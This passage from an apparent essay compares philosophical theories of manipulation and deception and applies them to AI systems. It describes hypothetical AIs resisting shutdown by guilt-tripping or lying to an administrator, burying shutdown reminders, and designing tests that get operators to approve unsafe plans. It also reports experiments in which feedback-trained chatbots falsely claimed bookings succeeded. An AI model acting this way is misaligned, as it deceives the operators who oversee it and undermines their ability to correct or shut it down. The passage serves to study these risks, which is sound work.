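The same experiments also give Stafford some support. After a conversation in which the AI corrected its false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start. An operator who checks the AI's claims can get such a correction before she acts. The participants had also all begun unsure, and confident people may be harder to persuade.

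Stafford expects lies to destroy an AI's influence over time. In an earlier essay, *Language models are persuasive*, he points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years without being able to persuade anyone of anything. If models start to spread lies, readers will learn not to trust them. That would be a serious problem for an AI that needed to persuade the same operator every week. But an AI that needed her to open a connection only once could still succeed after losing her trust, if it no longer needed her. Experiments that measure opinions can't settle whether it would still need her, because that depends on what the connection would let the AI do.

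Stafford also notes that people in the newest studies gave the AI an average of 14 minutes of sincere attention, perhaps more than most people give to opposing views in daily life. Some operators, however, spend the whole working day with an AI.

### Whether a winning message exists

There may be no message that would work. In the same essay, Stafford says that there are no "Words of Power" that unlock a person's mind. Persuading a determined operator might even be like trying to beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, which nobody can do, however intelligent, because no strategy wins against correct play.

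Suppose each message the AI could send to the security manager has some chance of getting her to open the connection. A more intelligent AI can come closer to finding the best message, but it can't find one that works better than that. If even the best message has only a one-in-a-thousand chance, because she has decided to refuse whatever the AI tells her, a superintelligence will almost certainly fail, just as an ordinary chatbot would.

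Kalla and Broockman's results are what one would expect if campaigns had no winning message left for most voters. But they tested only messages that people had thought of, and they say campaigns might develop better ones. Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers turned out to be persuadable after all. We can't infer from either result what the best possible message to a particular operator would achieve, so it is conjecture to claim either that a winning message exists or that none does.

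The AI can also choose what to ask for, and when. Even if it couldn't persuade the manager to open the connection tonight, it might persuade her to install a small update, or to open the connection next month, when the company is losing customers without it. Her deputy might say yes when she is on holiday. The AI needs only one of these attempts to work. But the company can reduce those opportunities before the AI makes any request, for example by deciding which changes it will refuse and giving neither the manager nor her deputy the power to make an exception.

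## Is manipulation a kind of deception, or deception a kind of manipulation?

A company could also forbid its AI to manipulate anyone, but someone would have to decide what counts as manipulation, which philosophers have debated since the 1970s. They mostly agree that it is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. But smiling at a clerk or wearing a suit to a job interview also influences people without giving them reasons or threatening them, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. So philosophers have looked for something that manipulators have in common.

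In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle sorts accounts of manipulation into three groups. Some philosophers think that manipulation bypasses or undermines reasoning, some that it is a kind of trickery, and some that it is a kind of pressure. If manipulation is trickery, deception looks like an obvious case of it, but if manipulation is pressure, the two may have little to do with each other.

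### Three accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This is broader than requiring manipulation to bypass reasoning completely, which would exclude nearly everything except hypnosis and the kind of subliminal advertising that probably doesn't work. Their definition includes a surgeon who says that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate, rather than a 10 per cent death rate, because patients are more likely to agree when they hear it that way. It excludes nagging, such as a teenager asking for a new phone every evening for a month, because the influence isn't hidden.

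Moti Gorin thinks a manipulator can even use good arguments. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) retells one of his cases, in which James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. That includes giving people reasons the manipulator thinks are bad, giving them good reasons that don't motivate the manipulator, and using things unrelated to reasons, such as background music.

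Cohen objects that a friendly pat on a discouraged colleague's shoulder has nothing to do with reasons either. An ulterior motive also doesn't always make good advice manipulative. In one of his examples, David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, but he really wants her to bring her friend. This would simply be good advice if Dina had asked him whether to go, but it would look like manipulation if he had sought her out to say it, knowing that she was fond of him.

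Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to act for reasons rather than bypassing it. They interfere so that someone either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This leaves open whether a person's reasons depend on her beliefs or on the facts. A patient who wrongly thinks a drug is dangerous has good reason to refuse it given his beliefs, but good reason to take it given the facts. If his doctor frightens him into taking it, it is unclear whether she has made him act against his reasons or in line with them.

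Trickery accounts of manipulation extend the idea of deception beyond beliefs. Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator can do to emotions, desires and attention what a deceiver does to beliefs, for example by making someone feel guiltier than she should. This account judges what is fitting by the manipulator's own standards, so a mother who believes her son ought to be ashamed is not manipulating him when she tries to make him feel that way. Anne Barnhill's version adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion is typically not in the manipulated person's own interest.

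Emotional blackmail is hard to explain this way. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a terrible cook named Mark who tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. Mark need not be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion, because if he means it, she is right to be alarmed. Klenk suggests that manipulators are negligent because they choose how to influence people without caring whether the method shows those people any reasons. On this view manipulation doesn't require an intention to mislead, so the word would be easier to apply to an AI, whose intentions are in dispute.

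Mark's threat fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent in 1986, imagined a doctor who makes clear she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

But a waiter who mentions the most expensive wine first, because people tend to choose what they hear first, manipulates diners without pressuring them. The strength of the pressure also doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who likes toying with people and offers you a million dollars for the same shoes. The million may be harder to resist, but only the gang member is coercing you. Most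 philosophers who write about pressure claim only that some manipulation works by pressure.

Joel Rudinow combined two of these ideas in 1978. He defined a manipulator as someone who tries to influence another person's behaviour by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. He specified a weakness because he thought pressure was manipulative only when the manipulator expected the person to be unable to resist it. His definition covers both swindlers and naggers, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulators.

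In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that manipulative pressure works only when people act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. A parent who buys her child a phone to stop the nagging, for example, chooses immediate relief over what she thinks is best. On this account, all manipulators try to get someone to make a mistake in what they believe, feel or choose. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle applies this "Mistake Account" to every ordinary form of manipulation, from gaslighting to charm offensives.

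Cohen doubts that everyone who gives in to manipulation is making a mistake. In an example he takes from Barnhill, two parents are discussing whether to go camping when one of them calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and the children cheer. The other parent sees exactly what has happened and agrees to go, judging correctly that camping is better than disappointing the children. This seems to be manipulation, but nobody has acted against their own judgement. Noggle could reply that the first parent changed the situation and not the other parent's mind, and his 1996 theory did leave such cases out. Cohen thinks that changing a situation and changing a mind are too hard to separate for this reply to work.

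The problem may be the search for a definition. In his 2025 book, *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that no list of conditions fits every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that calling someone manipulative means seeing them as operating another person like a machine. The comparison fits better when, for example, the manipulator gets inside the person's head, exploits a weakness, hides what they are doing, or acts in a way nobody would expect in the situation. None of these is essential, and there is no sharp line where manipulation begins. On this view, it is hard to prove a claim about all manipulation, but one clear counterexample can still refute it.

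### Three views of how they are related

Robert Goodin argued in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980) that manipulation is always deceptive. His test for manipulation was whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against what the person would presumably want. The fullest defence of this view, according to Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, is a 2019 paper by Radim Bělohrad. Cohen reduces Bělohrad's argument to two premises:

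1. Manipulators always conceal their real intentions.
2. Concealing them gives the other person a false belief about what the manipulator has in mind, and this is deception.

If both premises are true, there is no such thing as honest manipulation.

Other philosophers think deception is always manipulative. This seems to follow from Noggle's theory, because a false belief is the clearest example of a faulty state of mind. Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville argued for this view directly in 2019, defining deception as purposeful, covert manipulation. Nagging is manipulation but not deception, because it is not covert.

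Cohen argues that manipulation and deception only partly overlap. Everyone accepts that some acts, such as confidence tricks, are both, but Cohen thinks each can also occur without the other. He had previously favoured treating deception as a subset of manipulation, in a footnote to *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen 2017), though he didn't argue for it there.

### Manipulation without deception

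Cohen tries to refute the premise that manipulators always conceal their intentions by describing a mother who dislikes a decision her grown-up daughter has made. The decision is trivial and none of the mother's business, but she reminds her daughter how hard it was to bring her up and asks how she could treat her this way. The daughter sees at once what her mother is doing and gives in anyway, because guilt from her mother always works on her.

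Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but thinks the real test is whether the manipulator could openly say what she is doing. The mother could hardly announce that she was about to make her daughter feel guilty and still succeed. Cohen doesn't see why that should be the test. Even if it were, the mother's silence about her aim would not deceive anyone, because the daughter isn't mistaken about that aim.

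Cohen adds that some influence works even after a full explanation. For example, there is growing evidence that placebos help patients even when their doctors have told them the pills are placebos. But a treatment that the doctor has honestly explained doesn't look much like manipulation, so the mother is the better example.

Bělohrad's other answer is that influence is coercion if people see what is happening and still can't resist. Cohen replies that this would turn open seduction into coercion, so an unfaithful husband could escape all blame by proving that someone had openly seduced him. He also points to drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors. The doctors know why the representatives have come, and the companies keep paying for the visits, presumably because they work. It would be strange to say that the companies were forcing the doctors to prescribe,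 and the daughter could also have said no.

Bělohrad's claim is about all manipulation, so one mother who is exactly as hurt as she sounds would be enough to refute it. This holds even if, as a defender of Bělohrad might suspect, the mother often pretends to be more hurt than she is.

In Cohen's next case, a drug company makes its tranquilliser pills blue because people associate blue with calm. Buyers come to believe, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's identical orange ones. Cohen argues that the company has manipulated its customers without deceiving them, since pills have to be some colour and no colour is true or false. He contrasts this with Kant's example of a man who packs a suitcase where others can see him so that they will think he is about to travel. Unlike the colour blue, packing a suitcase conveys a definite message, which may be false.

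Cohen thinks deceivers and manipulators interfere with people's judgement in different ways. A deceiver gives people false information, which their judgement then processes normally, while a manipulator interferes with how their judgement works, for instance by triggering a bias. Cohen concludes that someone deceives another person only if they communicate a falsehood and the falsehood itself convinces that person.

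Bělohrad could reply that the company hides its reason for choosing blue. Cohen answers that nobody expects sellers to reveal such things, and that it would be comic for a company to explain the thinking behind every colour, name, box and leaflet. A more serious objection is that most definitions of deception require only that someone intentionally cause a false belief, which the company did if it wanted buyers to think its pills were stronger. Cohen responds that this definition is too broad anyway. Someone who planted a false belief by stimulating another person's brain would be doing something terrible, but few people would call it deception. So the usual definition seems to need another condition, though not necessarily the one Cohen proposes.

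Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, agrees with Cohen that people can intentionally cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone, and thinks this happens even more often than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he rejects Cohen's definition of deception because it leaves out clear cases, and he proposes a different one. In one of Cohen's own examples, a man tells a false story so implausible that his listener doesn't believe it at first. The listener then reasons that nobody would risk telling such a story unless it were true, and ends up believing it, as the man planned. This isn't deception on Cohen's definition, because the listener was convinced by his own reasoning about the risk and not by the story, but most people would say that the man had fooled him with a lie.

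Fallis instead defines deception, roughly, as misleading people by giving them misleading evidence. On that kind of definition, the man with the implausible story is a deceiver, because his apparent willingness to take the risk is misleading evidence that the story is true. The drug company may not be a deceiver, since the colour of a pill is hardly evidence of its strength. So even if Fallis is right about Cohen's definition, there can still be manipulation without deception.

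Cohen's case of the shelf is less convincing. Nicole's neighbour Isaac feels worthless because of a slight disability left by a stroke. She needs a new shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry and is fond of her. She asks him to make it, and he is delighted. He thinks she came for help, but she came to help him. Cohen says that Nicole manipulated Isaac and hid her intention, but didn't deceive him. If so, concealing an intention is not always deception, and Bělohrad's other premise fails.

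Cohen argues that Nicole told the truth about the shelf and had no duty to explain her motives. Following the philosopher Thomas Carson, he holds that withholding information is deceptive only if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional obligation to provide it. Neighbours have no such duty, and if they had to announce every kindness, it would be much harder to help people without hurting their pride.

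But Nicole also expected Isaac to misunderstand why she had come, and her plan depended on it. That is deception on the usual definition, and people may be reluctant to call it that only because she was being kind. If she had admired his carpentry to get a free shelf, many of them would say she had deceived him about her motives, even though her words and her silence would have been the same. Still, Cohen doesn't need this case, because the mother's open guilt trip already shows that some manipulation is not deceptive.

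### Deception without manipulation

Larry lies about almost everything. His stories are believable and his listeners expect the truth, but he gains nothing from the lies and doesn't care what effect they have. He just enjoys making things up. Cohen says that Larry deceives people without manipulating them, because a manipulator has to intend to influence someone.

This case works only if Larry is a deceiver. If deception means intentionally causing a false belief, a man who doesn't care whether anyone believes him isn't deceiving anybody, even if people do believe him. Krstić and Saville can say this because they define deception as purposeful. Cohen admits that the case depends on a view of deception on which knowingly saying false things where people expect the truth is enough.

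Some philosophers go further and think deception needs no intention at all. *A functional analysis of human deception* starts from animals and plants, some of which deceive without being able to form intentions, and suggests that human deception also depends on what a behaviour is for. If that is right, and manipulation has to be intentional, as Cohen believes, then some deception is not manipulative. But if a plant can deceive without intending anything, it isn't obvious why manipulation should need an intention, and Klenk thinks it doesn't.

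Cohen's last case avoids this problem. Smith is in a bad mood and waiting at a traffic light when a passer-by asks whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer, but a true one might lead to another question, so he snaps "No clue!" and the man walks on. Smith does want the man to believe something false, so this is deception on almost any definition, but Cohen thinks it isn't manipulation.

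His reason is that manipulators pay attention to the people they manipulate. They work out what motivates them and include them in their plans, which is why people describe manipulators as pulling strings or pushing buttons. Smith needs no insight into the passer-by, has no plans for him, and only wants to get rid of him. Cohen compares the lie to forcibly turning someone's head so that he can't see what is in front of him, which would make it more like coercion than manipulation.

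Noggle could reply that Smith gave the passer-by a false belief to make him go away, and so got what he wanted by causing a mistake. Smith didn't need to study the man because he already knew how nearly everyone responds to "No clue!". Krstić and Saville could add that the lie worked only because the passer-by didn't notice it. If it sounds odd to call Smith manipulative, that might be because the lie was so small and careless, or because people usually just call it a lie.

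Cohen himself calls the case suggestive rather than decisive. It shows that people don't usually describe a blunt lie as manipulation, which matters if the definition is meant to capture how people use the word. But someone who wants to know what is wrong with manipulation might reasonably put Smith's lie and the mother's guilt trip in the same category.

The case also leads Cohen to conclude that misleading someone without lying may be more manipulative than lying to her. A liar can rely on people to understand plain words, but someone who misleads with hints has to work out what the other person will infer from them, which takes more of the insight that Cohen associates with manipulation.

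### Which of the two is worse

In 2017 Cohen argued that deception is normally worse than manipulation. He reasoned that people have a duty not to tell others falsehoods, while making sure that others reason well about what they hear is at most a duty to help, and duties to help are usually weaker. He also thought that nobody could live without manipulation in his broad sense, which includes smiling to put people at ease and waiting for a good moment to ask a favour.

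Fallis finds the consequences of this hard to accept. Much of what happens online leads people into false beliefs without deceiving them in Cohen's sense. If deception were always the greater wrong, these practices would be morally better than lying. Fallis's own definition gives no reason to think that deception is worse than other manipulation.

By 2023 Cohen was more cautious. He thinks manipulation and deception only partly overlap, so he argues that proving one is morally wrong proves nothing about the other. He mentions that deception might sometimes be the lesser wrong, because the philosopher Todd Long thinks people who act on false information are still responsible for what they do, but may not be if someone else has taken control of how they decide.

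In their 2025 books, Noggle and Cohen disagree about whether manipulation is bad. Noggle thinks it is bad because mistakes are bad, although that may not explain why its victims often feel violated and not just mistaken. Cohen thinks manipulation is not even typically bad. In his view, it seems typically bad because people picture the worst cases and overlook all the small manipulations that smooth over awkwardness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle replies that people normally use the word to criticise someone, and that even with a neutral definition, philosophers would still have to explain what is wrong with the bad cases. The debate continues, and the Journal of Practical Ethics's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) lists a new paper by each of them based on his book.

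Harm can't fully explain why manipulation is wrong, since manipulation sometimes helps people. Noggle gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into staying away. That may be the right thing to do, but it would have been better to find another way. Renzo thinks manipulation is wrong because the manipulator turns someone's own power to make decisions against her and uses it for the manipulator's purposes, even when one of those purposes is her happiness. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself and thinks it is wrong only when it violates some other right the person has.

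None of these arguments shows that one of the two is always worse. Smith's lie wasted a few minutes of the passer-by's time. A parent who plays on a child's guilt for years can do far more damage without saying anything false, and it is hard to see why Smith's act should count as the greater wrong just because it was a lie.

### The plea to the administrator

Suppose an AI tries to stay on until Monday by truthfully reminding its administrator that the last shutdown she performed went wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation, deception or both.

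For Bělohrad, whether the reminder was manipulation depends on whether the AI hid its purpose. If the administrator took the reminder for friendly concern, she had a false belief about what the AI was doing, so it deceived her. But if the AI had first told her that it wanted to stay on and hoped the memory would make her hesitate, it would have hidden nothing, and Bělohrad could no longer call the reminder manipulation. He could call it coercion, but that fits poorly because she can easily ignore it. This is awkward because the guilt might sway her just as much in either case.

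Noggle would ask whether she is making a mistake. If she forgot to make a backup last time and hasn't made one today, some unease is appropriate and the reminder may be useful. If the real cause was a faulty disk and the AI knows it, the AI is trying to make her feel undeserved guilt, which is manipulation even if it admits its purpose. The plea is also manipulation if she sees through it but postpones the shutdown against her better judgement. Krstić and Saville would call the plea deception only if the AI was manipulating her covertly.

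Cohen would probably call it manipulation, since the AI found something she was sensitive about and used it when she had no time to think. He would not call it deception merely because the AI kept quiet about its purpose, just as he does not in Nicole's case. But an AI talking to the person about to shut it down is more like an employee with a conflict of interest than a neighbour who wants a shelf. If its operators have told it to disclose such conflicts, or clearly expect it to, its silence could be deception on Cohen's view.

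The philosophers would all call the AI's lie that the hospital job is still running deception, but they disagree somewhat about whether it is also manipulation. It is on Noggle's theory and on Krstić and Saville's. Cohen could agree, even though a false "yes" to a direct question takes no more insight than Smith's "No clue!", which he does not count as manipulation. Smith only wanted to be rid of the passer-by, whereas the AI needs the administrator to keep it running, which gives her a part in its plan.

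The same goes for most lies an AI might tell to gain power through its operators, because the AI would want the operators to do something for it. An AI that answered "nothing unusual" to a routine inspection, just to make the inspector go away, would be more like Smith.

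## How an AI could manipulate without saying anything false

An AI that wants its operator's approval may only have to choose which test she sees, without lying to her or playing on her feelings. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) found that you can often change a perfectly rational person's decision by choosing what she learns, even if she knows exactly why you chose it. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, but the numbers work equally well for an AI and its operator.

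### A test that favours the AI

Suppose an AI draws up plans for changing a company's network, and an operator approves or rejects each one. Three in ten plans are safe, and at first neither she nor the AI can tell which. She thinks approving an unsafe plan is exactly as bad as rejecting a safe one, so she approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI wants her to approve every plan. With no other information, she rejects them all, because each is only 30% likely to be safe.

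The AI then proposes a test that every safe plan passes, and that 3/7 of unsafe plans also pass. It tells her both figures, runs the test in front of her and reports every result. When a plan passes, she can work out the probability that it is safe:

(0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That just reaches her threshold, so she approves. Out of 100 plans, she approves all 30 safe ones and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Her approvals rise from 0 to 60, and half of them are mistakes.

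| Per 100 plans | Approved | Unsafe but approved | Safe but rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The AI's test | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

She is right 70 per cent of the time with or without the AI's test, which only replaces one kind of mistake with another. A perfect test would make her right every time, but it would halve the AI's approvals, so the AI doesn't offer one. The AI's method would also work without the exact tie at 0.5. If the AI made the test slightly harder to pass, so that 29 unsafe plans passed, she would have a positive reason to approve and the AI would lose only one approval.

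This works because the AI loses nothing when a plan fails the test, since the operator would have rejected that plan anyway. The AI can therefore choose a test that leaves her certain when she rejects a plan and barely willing when she approves one. Rational updating requires only that her beliefs after the test average out to her starting belief of 0.3, and they do, because she ends up at 0.5 six times in ten and at 0 the other four.

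In a case like this, the largest share of plans the AI can get approved is the operator's initial probability that a plan is safe divided by the probability she requires, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating, including lying, would do better against such an operator. If the AI called every plan safe, she would ignore it. So even a superintelligence could not get more than 60 approvals in 100 from a perfectly rational operator who knew what it wanted and started from the same estimates. This makes precise Stafford's view that the facts limit what anyone can talk people into. But their model excludes payments and anything else that changes what the operator stands to gain or lose, and no real operator reasons this perfectly.

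The operator can lower the limit by requiring a higher probability that a plan is safe before she approves it. If she thinks approving one unsafe plan is as bad as rejecting nine safe ones, she will require a probability of 0.9. The AI's best test then passes only 1 in 21 unsafe plans, and she approves about 33 plans in 100, of which about 3 are unsafe.

She could also run the test twice. If the two results were independent, only about 13 unsafe plans would pass both times, and she would be right about 87 plans in 100. But an AI that expected this could propose an easier test that 65 per cent of unsafe plans pass each time. About 3/7 of them would then pass twice, so she would do no better than with one run of the original test. A second run helps her much more if the AI didn't expect it or didn't choose the test.

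This depends on the operator knowing how the test works and getting the true result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases where this roughly holds. American prosecutors have to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals only consider trials that the researchers registered before enrolling any patients. A company that logged every test its AI ran would create similar conditions. Logging is a sensible precaution against lies, but it would also make the AI's evidence believable enough to persuade the operator.

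In *Bayesian persuasion*, the economist Tadepalli relates the model to worries about persuasive AI, but cautions that in most cases nobody could list all the possible states of the world. The network example avoids this problem because it has only two states, safe and unsafe, but somebody still has to know that three plans in ten are safe. If the operator gets that figure from the AI, the AI has an obvious opportunity to lie.

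### Whether the open test is manipulation

Kamenica and Gentzkow write of a sender with "the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit", though they don't define manipulation. The operator has no false belief and the AI has hidden nothing from her, so this isn't manipulation if manipulation has to be hidden or has to make someone commit an error. On Cohen's view it looks more like manipulation, because the AI has worked out exactly where her threshold lies and designed the test to just reach it.

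*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that openness makes influence rational persuasion only if the openness is full and not selective. By that standard the test is a borderline case, because the AI told the operator everything it learned but was selective about what to learn.

If she can refuse the AI's test and order a better one, this seems closer to hard bargaining than to manipulation. If she can't, the main problem is that the AI controls her evidence, and calling its behaviour manipulation adds little. It would be a much clearer case of manipulation if the AI put the 3/7 figure on page 40 of its report, knowing that she is busy and will read only the word "passed" on page 1. The AI would still have said nothing false, but it would be relying on her not noticing the figure.

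### Influence on things other than belief

An AI that sorts an administrator's alerts has some control over her attention. On the Friday she is due to shut it down, it could list thirty genuine faults above the reminder to replace it. She might know about the shutdown and still not get to it before she goes home. Something similar may already happen on social media, where systems choose posts to keep people engaged. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that companies have had to push angry posts and clickbait back down the rankings. The companies' recommender systems may have learned to promote angry posts because they hold attention, although users' sharing habits could also explain why those posts ranked highly.

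Mood can affect a decision even when someone has the facts right. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The person might form a false belief by overestimating the danger of flying, or they might know the accident rate and still be too frightened to board. An AI could similarly discourage an operator from shutting it down by telling true stories about shutdowns that went wrong.

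Some users also become attached to their software. Gabriel and colleagues describe research on voice assistants, such as Siri and Alexa, in which users who felt close to their assistant were reluctant to replace it with an equally capable one. Human designers had written those assistants' jokes and friendly remarks in advance. This is only modest evidence about administrators, who answer to managers and don't usually choose their systems for company. But replacing an AI is one of the main things an operator can do to it, and an operator can be reluctant to do so without believing anything false about how well the replacement works.

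People can also come to depend on someone they neither like nor trust. Binder gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job carried almost no formal power. Johnson persuaded senators to swap committee seats so that more of them got the ones they wanted. They were better off, but they knew they might get no more favours if they annoyed him. He gained immense power even though many of them disliked and distrusted him.

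An AI that arranged budgets, holidays and computer time for a company's managers could end up in the same position. Each manager might prefer that it had less influence overall. But a manager who refused its help would lose all the benefits of that help and hardly slow the AI down, because the others would go on accepting. Every bargain could be honest, and the managers could see exactly what was happening. Binder thinks competition between AIs might limit this, but also that a small lead could grow until one AI won nearly everything.

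Linch describes expectations that make themselves true, such as when each general supports a coup because he thinks all the others do. Suppose four administrators must all agree to give an AI an internet connection, and none wants to be alone in objecting or agreeing. The AI tells each of them that it expects the other three to say yes. If they believe it, they all say yes and the forecast comes true. If the AI had told them to expect a refusal, that forecast could have come true too. The AI has changed what they believe, but the new belief is true because the AI's forecast helped make it true.

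### Whether manipulation needs an intention

We would naturally say that a person who buried a reminder under thirty alerts was manipulating the administrator. It is less clear whether software manipulates anyone when it ranks alerts by how quickly people respond to them. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that AI assistants can literally intend to give someone a false belief, but they add that researchers can define intention in ways that apply to such systems.

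Carroll and colleagues identify four factors that a definition of manipulation by AI might include. They call them incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. To find incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of what the system decides, what those decisions affect and what the developers reward. If a path runs from the decisions through a person's mood or beliefs to the reward, the system has an incentive to change them. It may still never act on that incentive, for example because it hasn't had enough training to discover that it can. An untrained system could also do something manipulative by accident, without any incentive.

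Intent separates such accidents from a reliable pattern. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. One practical sign of intent is that the system adapts. If the administrator stopped responding to guilt and the AI switched to flattery, that would suggest it was aiming for a delay and that its mention of her last shutdown was not accidental.

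Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. This division has no category for the mother in Cohen's example, whose daughter recognizes the guilt trip and gives in without being forced. Awareness also comes in degrees. The administrator may know that an AI sorts her alerts without knowing how the order affects her.

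Harm is hard to define because it requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. People's opinions change anyway, so a system has not necessarily harmed someone whose views have shifted. Some influence that works against careful thought may even do good. Carroll and colleagues mention that making organ donation the default greatly increases the number of donors, because people tend to leave defaults alone. They don't settle on a definition that combines the four factors, and they point out that both including and omitting each factor creates problems.

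The network test clearly involves incentive and intent, because the AI had an incentive to get approvals and chose the test for that purpose. But it hid nothing, and whether it did harm depends on whether approving an unsafe plan is worse than rejecting a safe one. Software that learned to bury reminders would have an incentive, would be covert and could do harm, but it might have no intent. Even if the administrator fails to run the shutdown as a result, the software is not manipulating anyone if manipulation requires intent.

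### A formal definition of deception

Deception is somewhat easier to define formally than manipulation, because it involves a particular false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates a definition that Ward developed with other colleagues. The definition depends only on how systems behave, so we can use it without settling whether they have minds.

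On this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. It intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one course over another, so that it wouldn't mind taking the other course if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent S then deceives an agent T about a statement if:

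1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the statement, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the statement.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. The first player, who is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, chooses whether to defend or retreat. The opponent sees that choice but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only if the player is weak. The first player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. A weak player who retreats will be attacked and get 1 point. If it defends instead, it looks the same as a strong player, avoids an attack, and gets 2. The opponent holds back, as it would if it had seen that the player was strong, so by the definition it falsely believes that the player is strong. The weak player would have retreated if it had been sure of avoiding an attack, so it intended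 to cause the opponent's decision not to attack. It has therefore deceived the opponent without making any statement.

The definition gives an odd result for the network test. When an unsafe plan passes, the operator approves it, as she would have if she had observed that it was safe, but she would have rejected it if she had observed that it was unsafe. By this definition she believes the plan is safe, though she would put the probability at only 0.5. The AI chose the test to get her approval and need not believe that the plan is safe, so it has arguably deceived her even though she could see every figure. This happens because the definition infers beliefs from decisions, and people often act on things they merely think likely enough. A more exact definition would have to compare her confidence with the confidence the evidence justifies, and here the two would match exactly.

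The formal definition also excludes manipulation that doesn't involve a false belief, such as using the administrator's unease about her last shutdown. A developer could try to prevent both problems by training an AI so that it is never rewarded for influencing people. When Sahbane and colleagues tried this in their games, it stopped the deception in the war game, but the player learned nothing in another game where it could score only by helping a partner guess a number. An AI that is never rewarded for influencing people has no reason to learn to teach or advise them either.

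### How training on approval can teach manipulation

Developers usually give AIs a reason to influence people by training them partly on what people like. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested where this could lead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small language model that already had safety training and, without telling it to manipulate anyone, trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

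Some simulated users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot admitted this, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they gave good ratings when it did. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

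Most real people probably wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues made only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users susceptible to it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged them to do harmful things, while giving the others sensible advice. Users were often described as gullible or dependent, but the effect persisted when Williams and colleagues left out such hints. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy found no difference between this model and the original.

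Williams and colleagues then had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about successful bookings. Instead, it learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. It may well have been telling the truth about the weather. Williams and colleagues thought this seemed harder to detect than the lie.

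They also let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and it was often willing to manipulate people for their supposed benefit. This isn't strong evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reaches an answer, and this model seemed to have learned to find excuses for whatever had earned good ratings. The experiment shows that ratings from people who respond badly to honesty can teach a model to manipulate them, but it involved no real users, so it doesn't show how often real ratings have this effect.

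Newer work gives a clearer account of how a small bias can grow. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers, a scoring model learns their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well. Suppose a share *p* of the original model's answers agree with a user's mistake and the rest correct it. In an idealised version of the training, each answer becomes more or less common according to a weight that grows exponentially with its score. If the average weights are *a* for agreeing answers and *c* for correcting ones, the share that agree becomes:

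*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*)

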